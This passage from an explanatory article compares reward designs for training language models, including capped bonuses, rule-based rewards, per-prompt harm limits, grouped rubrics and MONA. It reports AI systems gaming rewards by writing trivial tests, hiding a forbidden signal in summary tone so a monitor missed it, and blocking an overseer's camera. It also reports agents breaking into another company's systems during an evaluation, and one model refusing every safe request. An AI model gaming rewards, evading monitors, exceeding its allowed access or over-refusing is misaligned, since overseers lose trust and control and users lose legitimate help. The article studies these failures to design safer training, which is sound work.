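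Developers also began to talk about slowing down together. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for "pacing the frontier", which meant slowing progress in capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of other leading American AI companies soon voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and external auditors later that month.

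If every developer used a flat reward and auditors could inspect the training, an agreement could remove the competitive disadvantage of using one. The accord contains no such commitment, and such an agreement would still leave some of the pressure in place. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which applies an economic model to the accord, attributes the pressure to race to impatience for future profits, harm that falls on others, and the contest between firms. An agreement can weaken the contest, but a single firm can still be impatient, which fits Leike's point that performance taxes are unwelcome even without competitors.

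### What outcome-maximizing rewards cost

A developer that drops the flat reward faces other problems. If a reward ranks the best answers wrongly, longer training makes the model worse, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with a weak grader. Models trained to score well can also cheat when people use them, as Redwood Research reported of Claude Opus 4.6. Shah and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which agents that exploited their reward often wrote out their plan to do so in their reasoning. None of this evidence compares a flat reward with a rising one, and pass/fail tests can encourage cheating too.

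Failures can also delay a developer. According to the testing organization METR, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems in July 2026, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks. At 14 index points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point. If an outcome-maximizing reward gained a developer two points but caused four such pauses before the next release, the delays would cancel the gain.

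Developers can't easily work out in advance how to balance capability against safety. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can predict the point where further optimization of an imperfect measure starts to do harm, and concludes that general-purpose AI systems need a fixed limit on optimization. The argument is theoretical and includes no evidence from deployed models. If it is right, a developer that removes the reward's upper limit can't know whether the result will be useful capability or future failures.

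The net tax can be negative if failures cost enough. Suppose that ranking the answers adds $1 of value to the average task. In the earlier examples, a record-deleting patch that appeared once in 100,000 outputs under the base policy could become 4 times as common under the flat reward and 50 times as common under the ranked one. Over 100,000 tasks, ranking would then add $100,000 of value but cause up to 46 more deletions. At that maximum, the tax is negative if each deletion costs more than about $2,200, because the model trained with the flat reward is then worth more to customers overall.

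Customers may still choose the ranked model, because they see the extra dollar on every task but the deletions only rarely. About 95% of customers who run 100 tasks a year with it will see no deletion that year, so from their own experience it will seem better. Competition could therefore push developers toward outcome-maximizing rewards even where those rewards do more harm than good.

The pressure would be weaker if someone collected failure reports from many customers and published the rates, or if developers had to pay for the damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can change what is profitable. A bank that loses its customer records may care more about a low deletion rate than a faster billing job. A hobbyist with a backup may not, so the same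 developer could find a flat reward profitable for one product and too expensive for another.

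## Can penalties for defects be combined with a limited reward for quality?

A developer can combine penalties for defects with a bonus for quality. Capping the bonus limits how much more common any exploit can become. Most published designs leave the quality part of the reward uncapped but restrict it in other ways, such as withholding credit from answers that fail a critical requirement.

### When a missed opportunity counts as a defect

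One way to deny the 600-line billing patch full marks is to let the critic list "a much better patch was possible" as a defect. Taken literally, this removes the flat top. Write *v*(*y*) for the quality of an answer and *V* for the quality of the best answer available. If the critic subtracts one point for every point by which an answer falls short of the best, the reward is

$$R(y) = -(V - v(y)) = v(y) - V$$

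Since *V* is the same for every answer to the prompt, it cancels out, and the reward is outcome-maximizing.

A pass/fail critic has a different problem. In the earlier example, 75% of outputs had a detected defect (group A), 24% were routine (group B) and 1% stood out (group C). If the critic passes only group C, the pass rate drops from 25% to 1%, and the quantilizer bound, 1/*p*, rises from 4 to 100.

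In practice, the best alternative the critic knows of may be the patch that runs in two minutes. The fifty-minute patch then loses 48 points and the two-minute patch loses none. A patch that finishes in one minute by skipping records also loses none, so it has no advantage over the legitimate two-minute patch. The reward is flat again, but only for answers at least as good as the best one the critic knows of. Any design that penalizes opportunity cost has to specify how far above "acceptable" the reward keeps rising, and how steeply.

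### A capped bonus

Suppose group A keeps its penalty of 5*b*, but the bonus for C is *mb* instead of 5*b*. The formula for π* then multiplies the probability of each C output by *e*^*m*/*Z*. Because *Z* is never smaller than *p*, no output can become more than *e*^*m*/*p* times as common, so the bonus loosens the quantilizer bound by a factor of *e*^*m*.

| Bonus for C | Share of C after training | Increase in C | Limit for any output |
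|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 3.9 times | 4 times |
| 1*b* | 10.0% | 10 times | 11 times |
| 2*b* | 23.2% | 23 times | 30 times |
| 3*b* | 45.0% | 45 times | 80 times |
| 5*b* | 85.8% | 86 times | 594 times |

With a bonus of 2*b*, 75% of outputs are still routine, but outstanding outputs, and any exploits that earn the bonus, are about six times as common as with penalties alone. Group C started at 1%, so it can't become more than 100 times as common, but rarer outputs can come close to the limit in the last column. If only one output in 10,000 earned the bonus at the start, a bonus of 2*b* would make such outputs about 29 times as common, and a bonus of 5*b* about 550 times.

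A developer can also choose an acceptable level of risk first and use it to set the bonus. To ensure that no output becomes more than *F* times as common, the bonus can be at most *b* × log(*Fp*), using the natural logarithm. For *F* = 10 and a pass rate of 25%, the limit is 0.92*b*. At a pass rate of 10%, the penalties alone may already make some outputs ten times as common, which leaves no room for a bonus.

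A cap is useful when the developer doesn't know what share of C consists of exploits and wants to limit the damage in case that share is high. If the developer knew the share and how much damage the exploits did, the cap would be pointless. The average value of an output changes linearly with C's share of all outputs, so the best bonus would be either zero or as large as possible.

The cap has to apply to the total bonus, or the model could collect many small bonuses. It should also be smaller than the smallest penalty. If one defect subtracts 5*b* and the total bonus is capped at 2*b*, the best defective output scores −3*b*, which is always lower than the score of a clean one.

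GRPO can undo the cap, because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of eight passing patches earns the bonus, that patch gets the same advantage whether the bonus is 2*b* or 200*b*. A developer who wants the cap to control the strength of training has to leave out that division.

### Penalties added to a helpfulness score

OpenAI has combined penalties with a quality reward by adding the two. In 2024, Mu, Helyar and colleagues, in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, took a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a score based on written rules:

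$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Most of the features φ are a language model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the response is true, such as that it contains an apology or criticizes the user. The rules rank responses to each kind of request. When a request calls for refusal, a brief, polite refusal ranks first, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and compliance ranks last.

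To set the weights *w*, Mu and colleagues generated four responses of different quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. They then fitted the weights so that, as far as possible, the better response in each pair had a total reward at least one point higher. They needed only 518 human-labeled responses, which they used to tune the grader's instructions.

They compared the result with a model trained only for helpfulness and with one trained on human safety ratings as well. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them:

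| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Scores on four capability benchmarks hardly changed. The first model trained on human ratings had refused every safe request in the evaluation, because too few comparisons for such requests included a low-ranked refusal. The researchers corrected the data before making the comparison above. Rules avoid this problem because they subtract points whenever the model refuses unnecessarily.

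OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company had used these rewards since the launch of GPT-4. OpenAI made the rules strong enough to enforce safety but weak enough that the helpfulness score still guided things like writing style. It acknowledged that rules are hard to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay, which would also need human feedback.

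When the rule score and the helpfulness score are added together, high helpfulness can make up for a safety failure. The rule score is bounded because its features are probabilities or similarly limited numbers, but a learned helpfulness score usually has no fixed maximum. Suppose disallowed content lowers the total score by six points. If training produces an unsafe answer that scores seven points higher on helpfulness than a refusal, the unsafe answer gets the higher total. The fitted weights guard against this only for responses similar to those used to fit them.

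OpenAI's later method, safe-completion training, multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. A completely unsafe response therefore earns nothing, however helpful it is, but helpfulness can still offset smaller faults. For example, a response with a safety score of 0.8 and full helpfulness earns 0.8, more than a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.7. Yuan and colleagues report that the method made the remaining safety failures less severe, in a comparison that included the deployed GPT-5 and o3.

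### Thresholds on average and on every prompt

Instead of pricing each defect, a developer can set a minimum standard for some criteria and maximize another. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) takes this idea from Simon's satisficing and applies it while a model writes, without retraining it. For each token, its method, SITAlign, looks for the distribution π that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[Q_{\text{help}}] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[Q_{\text{safe}}] \ge T$$

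Each *Q* estimates the score the finished response will get if the model writes a given token next, and *T* is the threshold. The solution has the same exponential form as π*, with *Q*_help + λ*Q*_safe in place of the reward. The multiplier λ is zero when the most helpful policy already meets the threshold, so extra safety is then not rewarded.

The paper's argument for a threshold is based on a test of one harmlessness score, which ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged about 90% of responses that scored above −12 to be harmless, so raising the score further could improve only the remaining tenth. With the threshold set at −12, SITAlign had a 22.3% higher win-or-tie rate for helpfulness than a method that maximizes a weighted mix of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, but the other method did better on harmlessness. Raising the threshold made SITAlign's responses less helpful, and beyond a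 certain point it stopped making them more harmless.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether thresholds reduce reward over-optimization. Judging from the formula, they could do so only for the criterion with the threshold. SITAlign still maximizes the helpfulness score, so it can exploit errors in that score as far as the KL penalty allows.

SITAlign's threshold also applies only to an average over possible next tokens, so a very safe continuation can compensate for a dangerous one. The penalty that Peng and colleagues use, which counts every safe response as having zero harm, prevents such compensation. If *C* is the harm score and any value above zero is unsafe, their objective is

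$$\mathbb{E}\left[R - \lambda\,\max(C, 0)\right] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

During training, λ rises whenever the model produces unsafe responses, up to a set maximum, and never falls. The penalty for harm therefore keeps growing until the violations stop or λ reaches its maximum. Peng and colleagues compared their method, RePO, with two methods that limit only average harm. For the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca-7B, the results were:

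| Training | Change in helpfulness score | Safe according to the harm model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| SafeRLHF (average limit) | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO (average limit) | −0.19 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| RePO (limit on every prompt) | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

On a smaller Llama model, RePO was again the safest. The harm model classified 91.5% of its responses as safe, and GPT-4 classified 68.6% as safe. SACPO improved helpfulness much more, by 2.90 points compared with RePO's 0.16, but the harm model classified nearly half of its responses as unsafe.

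The harm model in the table is the same kind of model that provided the training signal, so GPT-4's judgments are the more independent check, though they cover a largely different set of prompts. The constraint was meant to hold on every prompt, but by either measure it failed on many. Among safe responses, the reward keeps rising with helpfulness, so a developer who wanted to limit exploits there would have to cap *R*.

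### Criteria that must hold together

When a reward adds up points for many criteria, a model can fail the one that matters and make up the lost points on easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses this to explain the finding by Mahmoud and colleagues that rubric scores can rise while answers get worse. The paper shows that how a reward combines the criteria matters even when their wording stays the same.

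Its method, ProRubric, sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns points only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Let *q* be 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, and let *W* be the total weight of a group. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Suppose a rubric for a medical emergency has five criteria about urgent care and five about home care, all of equal weight. An answer that meets every criterion except "call an ambulance" scores 90% if each criterion earns points separately, but 50% if a group earns points only when all its criteria are met. ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, such as one for delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains.

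With grouping, the gain from improving on one criterion depends on how often the model meets the others. In a group of five, getting the fifth criterion right earns an average of about 6% of the group's points if the model meets each of the other four half the time, and 81% if it meets each of them 95% of the time. The model therefore gains much more from completing a nearly finished group than from picking up isolated easy points.

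The experiments trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured two things. Coverage was the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness was the score on criteria that physicians had written and that training never used, such as whether the answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
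|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

When asked about a baby with a fever, the model trained on added points wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The ProRubric model wrote about half as much and met both. The third row shows that shortening the answers alone didn't solve the problem. Partial credit did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the improvement seems to come from judging related criteria together, and a strict veto may not be necessary.

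The last row is unusually close to a direct test of a flat reward on open-ended work. With a single group, the whole answer gets one pass-or-fail verdict, and every passing answer earns the same reward. Coverage was 1.5 points lower than with two to five groups, which is about as large as the variation between training runs, and appropriateness was no lower. In about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers, every answer got the same reward, so the model learned from only the remaining third. The test can't measure what a reward for excellence beyond the rubric would have added.

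ProRubric reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Points still add up across groups, so the reward still favors longer answers, and the trained model remained well below the untrained one on appropriateness. A model trained with supervision on ready-made answers to the same prompts scored higher on appropriateness (66.3) with about the same coverage, but did worse on medical exam questions (59.5, against 65.1 for ProRubric).

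### Approving steps without waiting for the outcome

An agent that works in several steps can earn even a flat reward dishonestly by making its own evaluation easier. For example, if it writes the tests for its own program, it can write tests that almost any program passes. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a remedy called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Shah and colleagues considered this kind of limit more promising than satisficing.

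In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for all the rewards that come after it. Under MONA, step *i* gets credit only for

$$r^{I}_i + r^{A}_i$$

where *r*^*I* is the immediate reward and *r*^*A* is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the outcome. An agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful. Setting up an exploit for a later step earns nothing unless the setup itself looks good to the overseer.

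Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both the same feedback:

- A language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, and its programs did badly on better tests that it never saw. The MONA model earned a lower reward during training but wrote programs that did better on the unseen tests.
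- A model rewrote loan applications without mentioning nationality and then made decisions from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, which a monitor failed to notice. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality.
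- In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both for double the reward. The MONA agent pushed in one.

The protection works only if approval doesn't depend on outcomes. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the hidden signals came back.

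MONA gives up effective strategies when the overseer can't see why they work. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought the move was a mistake until it turned out to be brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The paper gives no general figure for the performance lost. In the grid world, letting the agent learn from outcomes further ahead tended to improve its performance but made it more likely to block the camera. When the approval was unreliable, the agent had to learn from outcomes at least somewhat further ahead to do the task well. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because the harm those systems could do was still limited.

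MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, for example, a program could contain the expected answer to each test. MONA's reward also never levels off, because approval keeps rising the more promising a step looks. A developer could cap the approval, which would limit the reward for persuading the overseer that an ordinary step is brilliant.

### Matching the design to the task

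Nobody appears to have compared all these designs on the same tasks, so any advice on choosing between them has to rest on how they work and on separate experiments. The choice depends mainly on how costly a failure would be and how well the critic can rank work that already passes:

| Task | Cost of a failure | Ranking of good work | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel, tested before use | Low | Reliable, by timing it | Correctness check, then an uncapped reward for speed |
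| Billing patch | High | Reliable for speed, poor for hidden damage | Penalties plus a capped bonus for speed |
| Medical advice | High | Poor | Criteria that must hold together, with no bonus beyond them |
| Chat that includes dangerous requests | High on a few prompts | Fair | Harm penalty on every prompt, plus a capped helpfulness reward |
| Humor or tone in casual chat | Low | Rough | Threshold on the average |
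| Long task in which the agent affects its own evaluation | High | Better for single steps than for distant results | Myopic training with approval |
| Plan for entering a new market | High | Poor | Flat penalties, with a person choosing among the plans that pass |

For the billing patch, a developer could stop increasing the speed bonus at two minutes, the best time the critic knows to be achievable, and set the size of the bonus based on the pass rate and the acceptable risk of deleted records. A one-minute patch would then earn no more than a two-minute one until someone had checked how it saved the extra minute.

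Before adding a bonus, a developer can measure how well the critic ranks good work. Experts can compare pairs of answers that both pass, and the developer can check how often the critic prefers the same answer they do. If the critic agrees with the experts no more often than chance, the bonus adds risk without improving the work. High agreement justifies a larger bonus only if the experts also looked for the kinds of hidden damage that the critic tends to miss.
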